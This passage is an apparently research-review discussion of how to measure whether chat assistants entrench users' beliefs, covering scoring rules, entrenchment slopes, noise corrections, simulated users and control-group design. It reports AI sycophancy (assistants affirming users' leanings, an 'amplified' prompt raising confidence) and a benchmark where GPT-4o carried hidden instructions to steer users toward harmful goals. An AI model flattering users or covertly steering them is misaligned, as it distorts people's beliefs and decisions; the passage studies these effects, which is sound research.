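Participants may exaggerate to seem consistent, or pick any number to finish sooner. For claims with known answers, researchers can pay people in a way that makes honesty the best policy. One method uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The participant starts with a bonus and loses money in proportion to the score. If someone's real credence is p and she reports r, her expected score is

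p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²

which is lowest when r equals p. A parent with a credence of 0.70 expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.70, 0.25 if she reports 0.50 and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

Other bonuses can fail to reward honesty. Wu and colleagues paid participants extra for accuracy on the factual claims. If an answer counts as accurate whenever it is on the correct side of 50, participants earn the same for answering 51 as 99, so they have no financial reason to report how strongly they believe the claim.

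Researchers can't pay participants this way for opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't pay for answers about confidence, because most of their tasks depended partly on the participant's own preferences. They did pay 25 cents for guessing, within five percentage points, what other participants chose, but those guesses measure beliefs about other people. Payment may also make participants more careful than people chatting at home, so an experiment could underestimate entrenchment in ordinary use.

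### The entrenchment slope

The entrenchment slope describes how the change in belief depends on where people started. Researchers fit a straight line to the data:

change = b0 + b1 × prior

The prior is the credence before the conversation, and b1 is the slope. He et al. used this slope to study language models' reasoning, but it applies equally well to people.

If b0 is −5 and b1 is 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 100, a user who starts at 70 rises by 2 points on average, and one who starts at 30 falls by 2. If the assistant also pushed everyone up by 10 points, b0 would become +5 and the slope would stay the same. Unlike signed shift, the slope therefore separates entrenchment from a general push. But the user at 70 would now rise by 12 points, and the user at 30 would rise by 8, away from their original leaning. Because the slope is positive even in this case, a researcher also needs b0 to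 see whether both sides became surer.

For rational users the slope should be zero because of the martingale property, which means that before seeing new evidence, a Bayesian's expected future credence equals their present one. For example, the parent with a credence of 0.60 in hypothesis A thinks a positive study has a probability of 0.56 (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and it would raise her credence to 0.86. A negative study has a probability of 0.44 and would lower it to 0.27. The average of the two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.60, so her expected change is zero. If the same is true of everyone, a user's prior can't predict their change in belief, and b1 is zero.

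In practice the slope can be far from zero without any entrenchment. It can also be negative when entrenchment is present.

### Noise in the first rating

A parent whose credence stays at 70 might put the slider at 78 the first time and 70 the second, and so seem to have become less sure. If the first rating were 62 instead, the parent would seem to have become surer. On average, then, high ratings fall and low ones rise the second time, a pattern known as regression to the mean. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a paper on brain stimulation, explains that an error in the first measurement affects both the baseline and the change, in opposite directions. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) states that change scores in clinical trials always correlate with the baseline, usually negatively.

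The size of the error depends on the reliability of the first rating, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people. The observed slope is

observed slope = reliability × (1 + true slope) − 1

If the reliability is 0.8 and a chatbot entrenches beliefs with a true slope of +0.10, the observed slope is 0.8 × 1.10 − 1, or −0.12. A researcher with no control group would conclude that the chatbot made people more moderate.

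Researchers can detect the mistake by including a control group that doesn't chat. If the control group's beliefs don't change, its true slope is 0 and its observed slope is 0.8 × 1 − 1, or −0.20. Adding 1 to that observed slope gives the reliability, 0.8. The chat group's observed slope is 0.08 higher than the control group's, and dividing that difference by the reliability gives the chat group's true slope, 0.10.

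Other corrections don't need a control group. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* finds that Blomqvist's method, which adjusts the slope for a known amount of measurement error, gives accurate estimates from only two ratings. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, used an extra, earlier rating. They divided the covariance between the change and the earlier rating by the covariance between the two pre-change ratings. The error in the earlier rating doesn't affect the change, so it doesn't bias the slope. In their simulation of a perfectly rational agent whose beliefs they measured with noise, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was +0.002.

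Akke and colleagues developed the method for AI agents that choose scientific experiments. People might remember their earlier answer and repeat it, along with any error in it, so researchers would probably need to collect the two ratings some days apart. Correcting for noise also can't show how much people's beliefs would have changed without the chat, so researchers still need a control group.

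Noise also affects signed shift. Suppose a parent's real credence is 52, but she is equally likely to answer 42 or 62. If she answers 62, her next answer will be 10 points lower on average, and if she answers 42, it will be 10 points higher. Both changes count as moving away from her apparent leaning, so her expected signed shift is −10 even though her belief never changes. The same error occurs in the no-chat group, so comparing the groups removes it.

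### Users who are too cautious or too confident

Miscalibration also distorts the slope, and a no-chat group can't fix this. The martingale property guarantees that Bayesians expect their updates to average zero. The updates actually average zero only if their probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that claims they hold at 0.60 turn out to be true 60 per cent of the time.

Suppose people are too cautious. Of the claims they hold at 0.6, 80 per cent are true, and of the claims they hold at 0.4, 20 per cent are true. An honest assistant then gives them conclusive evidence about every claim, so their credence goes to 1 for each true claim and 0 for each false one. The average credence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for the first set and falls from 0.4 to 0.2 for the second. The change therefore goes from −0.2 to +0.2 as the prior goes from 0.4 to 0.6, a slope of +2. This is twenty times the slope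 of the entrenching chatbot in the last example, even though every user now knows the truth.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If 70 per cent of the claims to which people assign a probability of 0.9 are true, and 30 per cent of those to which they assign 0.1, the same evidence produces a slope of −0.5. An assistant that entrenched some beliefs while giving overconfident users a lot of information could easily produce a negative slope overall. The no-chat group doesn't correct for this in either case, because its members receive no evidence that would expose their poor calibration.

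Another test of rational updating has the same weakness. Augenblick and colleagues describe a result that holds however strong the evidence is: a Bayesian's average squared change in credence equals the average fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p × (1 − p). A smaller average squared change indicates underreaction. For claims to which the cautious users gave a credence of 0.6, the average squared change is 0.20 (0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6²), while uncertainty falls by 0.24. By this test they underreacted, although they fully accepted conclusive evidence.

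Splitting the results by whether the user's initial leaning was correct solves much of the problem. With the honest assistant, the signed shift is +0.4 for cautious users who leaned the right way and −0.6 for those who leaned the wrong way. Since 80 per cent leaned the right way, the average is +0.2. An assistant that flattered everyone could produce the same average by moving both groups 0.2 further towards their leanings, but the users who were wrong would then become surer of their mistake.

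Honest evidence should weaken mistaken beliefs on average across many claims, so a positive signed shift among people who are wrong is good evidence of entrenchment. This test requires claims with known answers, and an assistant may behave differently on those than on contested questions. For claims without known answers, a researcher could give another group the same facts in a balanced article. If the chat strengthens beliefs more than the article does, something other than the facts is probably responsible.

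### The ends of the scale

On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95. If a chatbot strengthened every belief by 10 points, this person would seem only half as affected as someone who started at 60. This limit lowers both the average signed shift and the slope, and it hides entrenchment in the people with the strongest beliefs. It may partly explain why strongly held beliefs moved less towards the AI's stance in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

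Random variation also pulls answers inwards near the ends of a scale, which can look like moderation. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence of this in the three tasks where participants had only two options. When they replaced those choices with participants' certainty that an option was best, they estimated that the chat narrowed the gap by 0.13 standard deviations rather than 0.21. In most other tasks, the no-chat group's choices were far from the ends of the scale, and being closer to an end didn't significantly predict more narrowing.

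A control group is subject to the same scale limits, but it can't give strong believers more room to raise their ratings. It is better to run a pilot and choose claims that most people rate between about 20 and 80. Studying people who are nearly certain requires a scale with finer steps at the ends, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Going from 95% to 99% is a change of only four points, but it takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 5.

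### Stating a belief

Asking people for a credence might itself commit them to it. Someone who has just answered 70 may feel that a much lower answer would look inconsistent, or may defend in the chat a view she had hardly considered. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the slider still showed the earlier rating when participants gave their second one, and 22.1 per cent of ratings didn't change. Some of these participants may have just returned the slider to the earlier rating. Writing out a view probably commits people more than giving a number does. In one experiment from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, participants wrote a social media post about the conspiracy theory before they discussed it with the chatbot.

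The no-chat group states its beliefs too, so the comparison removes any effect of stating them that is the same in both groups, but not one that occurs only in conversation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default opening message to the chatbot stated which way the participant leaned. A user who hadn't just been asked about their beliefs might not have mentioned this, and the chatbot would have had less to agree with.

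To find out how much asking for a rating before the chat affects the results, researchers could ask only a random half of the participants for one. If the final ratings of the two halves are equally spread out, the first question probably made little difference. Alternatively, researchers could collect the first rating a week before the chat, among many unrelated questions. This gives beliefs more time to change for other reasons, but the control group accounts for those changes on average.

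### Which measures to use

For factual claims, a good study would record which side each participant favours and their credence before the chat, after it, and after a standard piece of evidence. It would collect the same measurements from a no-chat group. Many of the claims should have known answers. Researchers should also reverse the wording of each claim for half the participants, so that a tendency to answer "true" isn't mistaken for a leaning towards one side.

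The main result would be the difference in signed shift between the two groups, reported separately for people who started out right and wrong. Participants' response to new evidence measures a kind of entrenchment that signed shift can't detect. The slope is a useful check for a general push in one direction, but it shouldn't be the main result unless participants are known to be well calibrated. For opinions, the best available measures are the signed shift in attitude and the gap between the two sides.

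| Result compared with no chat | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| People become surer whether they were right or wrong | The conversations entrench beliefs |
| People who were right become surer, and people who were wrong become less sure | Users are learning from the assistant |
| Both sides move towards the same answer, whether or not it is true | The assistant is persuading users of its own view |
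| Everyone becomes less sure, including people who were right | The assistant argues against whatever users believe |
| Credence doesn't change, but people respond less to evidence against their side | The conversations make beliefs harder to correct |
| People are surer of their final answer, but not of the side they started on | Users feel better informed, which may or may not be true |
| The slope is negative in both groups and about equal | The ratings are noisy, and the slope shows no effect of the chat |

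Real results will often combine these patterns. An assistant could teach users a lot about most claims and still entrench a few mistaken beliefs, and the average for people who were wrong would then be negative. Reporting results by topic makes such cases easier to find but makes each estimate less precise.

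## Measuring by proxy with simulated users, automated judges and logs

A human experiment can take weeks to produce a few thousand belief ratings, and training a model requires far more. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each training run had 500 steps, and in each step the model attempted 64 simulated court cases four times each. That makes 128,000 attempts per run, too many to ask people for a credence before and after each one.

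Researchers therefore use proxies, which are cheaper measurements that stand in for people's ratings. A language model can judge a text or play the user, and many logs of past conversations already exist. The model fees for He and colleagues' whole study of entrenchment in language models came to $1,500. It is difficult to find out whether a proxy's results match the ratings people would give.

### Automated judges

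He and colleagues had one model reason about a question while a second model, usually GPT-4o, acted as the judge. The judge gave a probability before reading any of the reasoning and another after each step. The researchers calculated the entrenchment slope by regressing the change in probability on the prior.

The questions came from three domains. The first was forecasting, with questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second was contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. In the third, the model had to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They did so with no special prompt, with a prompt to be critical of their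 prior opinion, and with a prompt to argue only for it.

Averaged over the six models and three prompts, the slopes were:

| Domain | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | +0.037 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | +0.102 | +0.072 |
| Paper review | +0.057 | +0.143 |

These slopes are per reasoning step, so a slope of 0.10 that held for five steps would compound to 0.61 (1.1⁵ − 1). With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. Forecasting had the lowest average slope with either method, although the paper's abstract gives it as an example of a domain more prone to entrenchment. Debate reduced the slope for forecasts and opinions but not for paper reviews.

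The prompts made little difference to the average slope, which He et al. report as 0.072 with the critical prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the one-sided prompt. The only three negative slopes for step-by-step reasoning came from paper reviews with the one-sided prompt, which should have produced the most entrenchment. The paper's average for step-by-step paper reviews, 0.086, matches the individual slopes only if these three are counted as positive. Either the prompt had an unexpected effect, or the measure can miss entrenchment that researchers deliberately induce.

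He and colleagues also compared the slopes with forecasting accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25. Combinations of model, prompt and method with larger slopes made worse forecasts. For step-by-step forecasts, the score was slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. This counts against the innocent explanation that the models started out too cautious and then learned from good reasoning, because larger slopes would then go with better forecasts. But the comparison ignored whether slopes were positive or negative, and the researchers did not show the same link for paper reviews.

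GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 with one human evaluator's and 0.72 with another's, on about 20 problems each, but judges whose ratings correlate can still share a bias. GPT-4o was also prompted to report its own belief as an independent observer, rather than the belief the text expressed. A positive slope therefore means that GPT-4o's credence moved further in the direction it already leaned as it read more of the text.

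The experiment had no users, so none of this measures whether users become entrenched. A model that reasons its way to certainty might pass that certainty on to users, but this would draw those who disagreed with it away from their initial leaning. A model with a slope of zero could still flatter people.

### Estimating a user's belief from the transcript

A judge could instead read a conversation and estimate how much it changed the user's belief. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates against people's own ratings. Its benchmark, Puppet, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. In some conditions, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful goal,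 such as buying something they didn't need, or towards a beneficial one.

The researchers first applied nine scores from existing tools that detect manipulation or rate persuasion. Eight did not correlate significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Developers therefore can't rely on scores that describe the assistant's language to measure its effect on beliefs.

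Asking models to predict the belief directly worked better. Four models read each transcript and the participant's first rating, then predicted the second. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. However, the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have been off by about 16 points, the average amount that participants' beliefs moved.

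Errors about individuals matter less if they cancel out across a group. Without personal details about the participants, GPT-4o underestimated the average change by 1.3 points and Llama 3.1 70B overestimated it by 2.8. If a judge's error is constant, it cancels out when researchers use that judge to compare two assistants. But Llama's errors were larger when the hidden goal was harmful, so they would not cancel out if the two assistants differed in that respect.

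Puppet is useful for testing judges because it is one of the few datasets that pair full transcripts with people's own ratings. It doesn't measure entrenchment itself, because the hidden goal determined the direction of the push regardless of the user's leaning, and there was no control condition without a chat.

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, tested whether models can follow a user's beliefs over a longer period. The benchmark contains 2,400 scripted series of 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values and products. Annotators recorded the user's beliefs after each session, and the tested model had to infer them. Its scores cover four things:

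- how accurately it follows changes that new evidence caused
- whether it leaves its estimate alone when there is no new evidence
- whether it notices when the user contradicts an earlier statement
- how much more often it revises its estimate with new evidence than without

With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following evidence-based changes and 0.61 for resisting unfounded ones, compared with 0.74 and 0.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

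The benchmark can't show that models nudge users towards new beliefs, because its creators fixed the user's lines before any tested model read them. Myakala and colleagues nevertheless interpret low resistance scores as a sign of such nudging. The formula for the score is also flawed because it depends on how closely the model's estimated change matches the direction of the annotated change. A user whose belief stays exactly the same therefore produces a perfect score whatever the model estimated. If the annotated belief shifts slightly, the formula penalises a model for getting the direction right.

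### Simulated users

A simulated user can respond to whatever the assistant does. Researchers give a language model a persona, such as the parent who favours later school starts, and ask for its credence. It then talks to the assistant for several turns and states its credence again. They calculate the signed shift and repeat this with other personas and topics. They can also run the same simulated parent from the same starting point with a different assistant or no chat, which they can't do with a real parent because she would remember her first conversation.

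The results are useful only if the simulated parent changes her mind as a real one would. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK. Participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs. They read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated the statement again, which gave 1,173 belief updates. Each model simulated every participant, using that person's real first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores.

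For five of the six models, the average final rating was not significantly different from people's. The average error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.90 points, depending on the model. Some of this error is unavoidable because people don't answer consistently. The models also changed their ratings more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. They tended to give too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. Their rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no correlation with people's.

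The pull towards neutral is a serious problem for measuring entrenchment, because a simulated user who drifts towards the middle has a negative signed shift even if the assistant did not cause the drift. An assistant that entrenches real people could therefore appear to moderate them. Comparing with a simulated no-chat group solves this only if simulated users also drift without a conversation.

All six models also produced the wrong distribution of starting beliefs when they had to generate them from participants' demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, and their final ratings were significantly biased as a result. Researchers can avoid this by surveying real people for their starting beliefs, which is much cheaper than having them all talk to an assistant. Long simulations remain risky because each new belief is the starting point for the next update, so errors can carry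 forward. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. Their participants read comments instead of chatting, so the models could be more or less accurate at simulating conversations.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated users' messages with what real WildChat users wrote at the same point in the conversation. Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of replies that challenged a view they had stated, and after 8.2 per cent of replies that endorsed one. The main simulator, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases. It reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a view that a judge model rated incorrect, it pushed back 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for real users.

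The simulator often argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. A simulated parent like this would be very hard to flatter into a false belief, so a sycophantic assistant would look harmless. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, but pushed back too often against both. Language models labelled all the messages in this study, and it measured pushback, which is not the same as keeping a belief.

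Simulated users can write like people and still behave differently. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), showing the simulator 14 examples of human messages raised its stylistic similarity to people from 0.88 to 0.97, but the simulated participants still behaved differently from real ones. The researchers therefore replayed real participants' messages to test cause and effect. For *Ask or Answer* (2026), three PhD students rated how well simulated users matched their assigned profiles across 100 dialogues. Such ratings can catch a simulated user that stops following its persona, but can't show whether its beliefs change as much as a real person's would.

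### Simulators that follow a rule of updating

Instead of describing a person and hoping for realistic beliefs, researchers can specify how the simulated user should update. One rule that Cheng and colleagues used, Grether's model, adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (Bayes factor)^β × (prior odds)^α

When α and β are both 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. A user with β below 1 gives evidence too little weight. The parent who underreacted to a new study, for example, would have a β of 0.32. A user with α above 1 gives too much weight to what she already believed. If α is 1.2, evidence that favors neither side raises a credence of 0.70 to 0.73 and lowers one of 0.30 to 0.27.

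Cheng and colleagues applied this and other rules to criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model played the court, saw the evidence in three rounds and stated its belief that the defendant was guilty. Large models could roughly follow a rule given in the prompt, but small ones could not do so consistently. The researchers therefore trained three small models with a reward that was highest when the stated belief matched the one the rule produced:

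reward = 1 − |stated belief − belief according to the rule|

Training reduced the models' average errors from 0.24–0.28 to 0.17–0.23 on rules they had practised, tested with new values for the exponents and other settings. Other models, trained only on Grether's rule, improved less consistently on different rules. They did worst on motivated updating, in which people trade accuracy against staying close to their earlier belief. Even the lowest average error after training, 0.17, is 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which could easily hide the effect of a conversation.

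Accuracy here means agreement with a formula, not with people. The closest comparison with human decisions used verdicts from 56,623 historical cases. Stronger models matched the verdicts about 5 to 9 per cent more often when prompted with a rule fitted to the judge than when prompted with a persona.

The choice of update rule also matters, because a simulated user with α above 1 becomes surer of her view even when a conversation gives her no evidence either way. Her growing certainty could then be wrongly attributed to the assistant. A simulated user meant to detect entrenchment caused by an assistant should respond properly to representative evidence but treat selected evidence as a random sample, which is the mistake Batista and Griffiths describe. Cheng and colleagues also tested their models on a related mistake, correlation neglect, in which someone counts overlapping pieces of evidence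 as independent. Measuring how often real users make either mistake with a chatbot requires human data.

### Conversation logs

Logs show real users asking about things they care about, which no simulation or paid experiment fully reproduces. But users rarely state how confident they are. If the parent writes "I wonder if later starts help" on Monday and "later starts obviously help" on Friday, a judge model could record a large increase in confidence, even though she might just have been in a hurry on Friday.

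Even perfect records of belief wouldn't show what caused a change. The parent could have read a newspaper article on Wednesday, or returned to the assistant because she had already become more convinced. Users also choose when to leave, and Huang found that real users were somewhat more likely to leave after the assistant challenged them. Those who remain in a long conversation may therefore be the ones the assistant agreed with. Comparing long conversations with short ones would then mix the effect of a longer conversation with differences between the users who stay and those who leave.

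A developer can solve part of this problem by randomly assigning users to different versions of an assistant and asking some of them about their beliefs. That would show which versions strengthen beliefs more, but not whether any of them strengthens beliefs compared with no chat. Ordinary logs are more useful for developing and checking the other proxies. They show how often people state a leaning and how they word their questions, and they provide real messages to compare with a simulator's.

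### Checking a proxy against people

A proxy needs to be tested on how well it compares assistants, because that is what it will be used for. Huang distinguishes between matching how often people react and matching how their reactions change when the assistant behaves differently. A simulator could match users' average credence across all conversations and still miss the difference between an honest assistant's effect on beliefs and a flattering one's.

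A reasonable validation would go as follows:

1. Randomly assign people to no chat, the unmodified model, an amplified model and at least one model designed to entrench less. Collect their credences before and after.
2. Run the same conditions on the proxy, with the same topics, questions and starting beliefs.
3. Use some of the topics to choose the proxy's prompts and settings, then stop changing it.
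4. On held-out topics, compare the proxy's estimate of each assistant's effect with the effect on people, separately for users whose initial leaning was right and wrong.

The proxy should put the assistants in the right order and get the size of their effects right. Suppose the average signed shifts compared with no chat, in points, are:

| | Unmodified model | Amplified model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
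| People | −3 | 0 | −5 |
| Proxy A | −6 | 0 | −10 |
| Proxy B | +2 | +5 | 0 |
| Proxy C | −3 | −5 | 0 |

Proxy A doubles every effect, so researchers could halve its results, provided the factor of two also holds on topics that weren't used to estimate it. Proxy B puts the three models in the right order, but a developer who relied on it would conclude that the unmodified model entrenches beliefs when it weakens them. Proxy C gives exactly the right effect for the unmodified model but is wrong about how the other two compare with it.

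This comparison needs many human participants. Changes in belief in Puppet had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so estimating one assistant's effect to within 2 points either way takes about 930 people in each group. Few researchers could afford this for every topic, so most would have to pool topics and couldn't check the proxy on each one.

If developers use the proxy's score as a training reward, training will favour any replies that the proxy overrates. Even if the proxy has already passed the test, developers would need to repeat the comparison with people, using replies from the trained model.

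## Establishing whether the unmodified model entrenches anyone

A developer who claims that training reduced entrenchment has to show first that there was some to reduce. This means finding that the unmodified model moves people further towards their initial leaning than a suitable comparison does:

baseline = average signed shift with the unmodified model − average signed shift in the comparison group

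If the baseline effect isn't clearly above zero, the unmodified model doesn't measurably entrench beliefs in that setting, and no later result can count as a reduction. Whether the effect is above zero depends a lot on what the comparison group does.

### What to compare the assistant with

Suppose a researcher recruits parents who lean one way or the other on later school starts, and gets these (invented) average signed shifts in points:

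| Between the two ratings, participants | Signed shift | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| discuss school starts with the unmodified model | +4 | |
| don't chat | 0 | Does the conversation strengthen beliefs? |
| chat with the model about holiday plans | +1 | Does it matter that they discussed this topic? |
| search the web about school starts | +4 | Is the assistant worse than the tool it replaces? |
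| ask another person for advice | +6 | Is the assistant worse than human advisers? |

The assistant entrenches users' beliefs by 4 points compared with no chat, which is the same amount as web search. This gives a developer a reason to improve the assistant, but sending users back to a search engine wouldn't reduce the entrenchment.

The essential comparison is with people who don't chat with the assistant, because entrenchment is defined as an effect of the conversation. But these people usually finish sooner, so any effect of the chat group's few extra minutes of thought gets counted as an effect of the assistant. A researcher can ask the group that doesn't chat to think about the topic for the same length of time, which changes the question to whether the assistant has a larger effect than reflection alone.

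An unrelated chat also equalises the time spent and any fatigue or good mood from chatting. But it may itself make people more confident. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic chatbots raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. If a flattering chat about holidays makes a parent more confident in general, subtracting its effect will hide part of the entrenchment.

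Advice from a person is the hardest comparison to standardise, since a friend, a teacher and a stranger would all reply differently. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. When the human consensus on a Reddit post did not support the writer, the models still affirmed the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Strangers on a forum that exists to pass judgement are probably harsher than a friend would be. These figures also don't measure how the replies affected users' beliefs.

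According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the same paper's experiments on people compared a sycophantic model with a critical or non-sycophantic one. A difference between the sycophantic and critical models' effects could mean that the sycophantic model strengthens beliefs, that the critical one weakens them, or both.

### Chatbots against web search

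*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 UK residents. Of these, 584 researched political issues with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and a comparison group of 563 used a search engine. The other 1,711 used GPT-4o, either with its default prompt or with instructions to be sycophantic or persuasive.

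Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. They then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again. The two topics they didn't research are close to a no-chat comparison, because they show how much ratings change anyway. Compared with those topics, research raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones, about equally with either tool.

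In the paper's statistical model, the estimated effect of research was 0.26 and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference from −0.09 to 0.13. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with one half as large as the effect of doing research at all. To show that the two tools are equal, the interval would have to fit inside the range that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, −0.05 to 0.05. The interval instead contains that whole range, and the researchers cite this as support for the tools being equal.

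A more serious problem here is that average belief in true and false statements can't reveal entrenchment. If half the participants accept a false statement and half reject it, an assistant that makes both halves surer leaves the average unchanged. So we can't conclude much about entrenchment from the finding that sycophantic instructions didn't change these averages. The trial's measure of extremism doesn't reveal it either, because it counted people who crossed the middle of the scale on political opinions, and a person who moves from 5 to 7 becomes more extreme without crossing the middle.

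Doing research also made participants' political opinions more progressive, by a similar amount with chatbots and with search. This one-directional shift moves some people towards their existing leaning and others away from it.

*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether attitudes strengthened when 194 people researched a debated topic, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a search engine. Attitudes strengthened for 16.3 per cent of chatbot users (16 people) and 17.7 per cent of search users (17 people). They weakened or changed sides for 17.3 and 14.6 per cent respectively, and the rest didn't change. With so few people, the study could only have detected a difference of more than about 10 percentage points. No group used neither tool, so we can't tell whether either one strengthened attitudes more than a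 second rating alone would have.

Even a precise finding of no difference between chatbots and search would not show whether chatbots entrench beliefs. People word their searches to fit what they already believe, so both tools might entrench beliefs equally, or neither might. The comparison is also becoming harder to run. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now show AI-generated summaries, so many people in a search group today would also be reading AI output.

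### An ordinary assistant against no chat

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included a no-chat condition. Its 30 tasks came from an earlier study by other economists, so the researchers couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. In one task, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would double but might get lost on the way. In others, they estimated a tax bill, split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or rated a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation.

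Each participant faced three or four tasks in each condition. After reading about a task and answering two comprehension questions, they chose between two leanings, such as "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". In the two chat conditions, they then talked for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The default opening message stated the participant's leaning, and only 14 per cent of opening messages differed from it.

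The ordinary assistant had instructions to be friendly and brief. The amplified model had the same instructions plus one sentence: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide."

| Compared with no chat, where relevant | Ordinary assistant | Amplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it supports the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
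| Share of its arguments that support the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between the two sides' choices | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD |
| Change in the gap between the two sides' confidence in their leaning | −0.05 SD | +0.12 SD |

The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap in choices in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of them the narrowing was significant at the 10 per cent level. It widened the gap significantly at that level in one task, where participants said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Chance alone would produce one or two significant widenings across 30 tasks.

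The amplified model moved the two sides further apart in confidence. People who chatted with it became surer that their original side was right, even though they chose much the same numbers as people who hadn't chatted. Confidence is closer to a credence than a choice is, and by this measure the amplified model did entrench its users, while the ordinary one still didn't.

Few specialists had expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers recruited through mailing lists in economics, psychology and human-computer interaction. Of these, 84.7 per cent correctly predicted that the ordinary assistant would be sycophantic, but 82.3 per cent expected a sycophantic assistant to widen the gap. Only 10 per cent predicted that the gap would narrow by at least 0.13 standard deviations, the estimate that matches the survey's wording.

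Experts who reply to a mailing list may not represent their fields, and a survey of opinion doesn't measure what chatbots do. But the survey is a good reason to test the baseline rather than assume we know the result.

### Why the two sides moved together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant gave people useful information they had overlooked. More than a third of the ordinary assistant's arguments went against the user's leaning, and those would have been the most likely to be new to the user.

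The accuracy results support this explanation over the possibility that chatting led some participants to answer at random. Random answers would also narrow the gap between the two sides. Without a chat, the two sides' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the result would look the same if about a fifth of participants answered at random after chatting. But random answers would have made errors larger in the seven tasks with a correct answer, and participants made smaller errors in those tasks after a chat with the ordinary assistant. The other 23 tasks don't allow this check, although people were more certain of their choices after chatting, which would be surprising if they were guessing.

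The amplified model helps rule out two other explanations. If obvious flattery had made people suspicious and driven them away from their leanings, more flattery should have driven them further away, but the opposite happened. If three extra minutes of thought had narrowed the gap, the amplified model should have narrowed it too, because its conversations were just as long. Extra thought could still have contributed if the amplified model's sycophancy cancelled out its effect. A group that chatted about something unrelated for three minutes would have shown whether extra thought played a part.

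None of these checks shows whether people reasoned better or just accepted the assistant's answer. Copying a correct answer reduces errors as much as understanding it does, and most of the tasks have no correct answer. In some published transcripts, participants seem to have copied the assistant. One who leaned towards savings told the ordinary assistant that a 15 per cent loss would bother them. The assistant asked whether an 80/20 split would feel better, and the participant put $200 of the $1,000 in the stock fund. Another leaned towards contributing little to a shared pot, heard that 40 to 50 per cent was a possible middle ground, and contributed $1.61 of $3.

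We don't know what either person would have chosen alone. But an assistant that habitually proposes compromises would bring the two sides together whether or not a compromise was sensible. Participants' guesses about what other people chose also moved 0.11 standard deviations closer together, so they may have taken the assistant's replies as a sign of what is normal.

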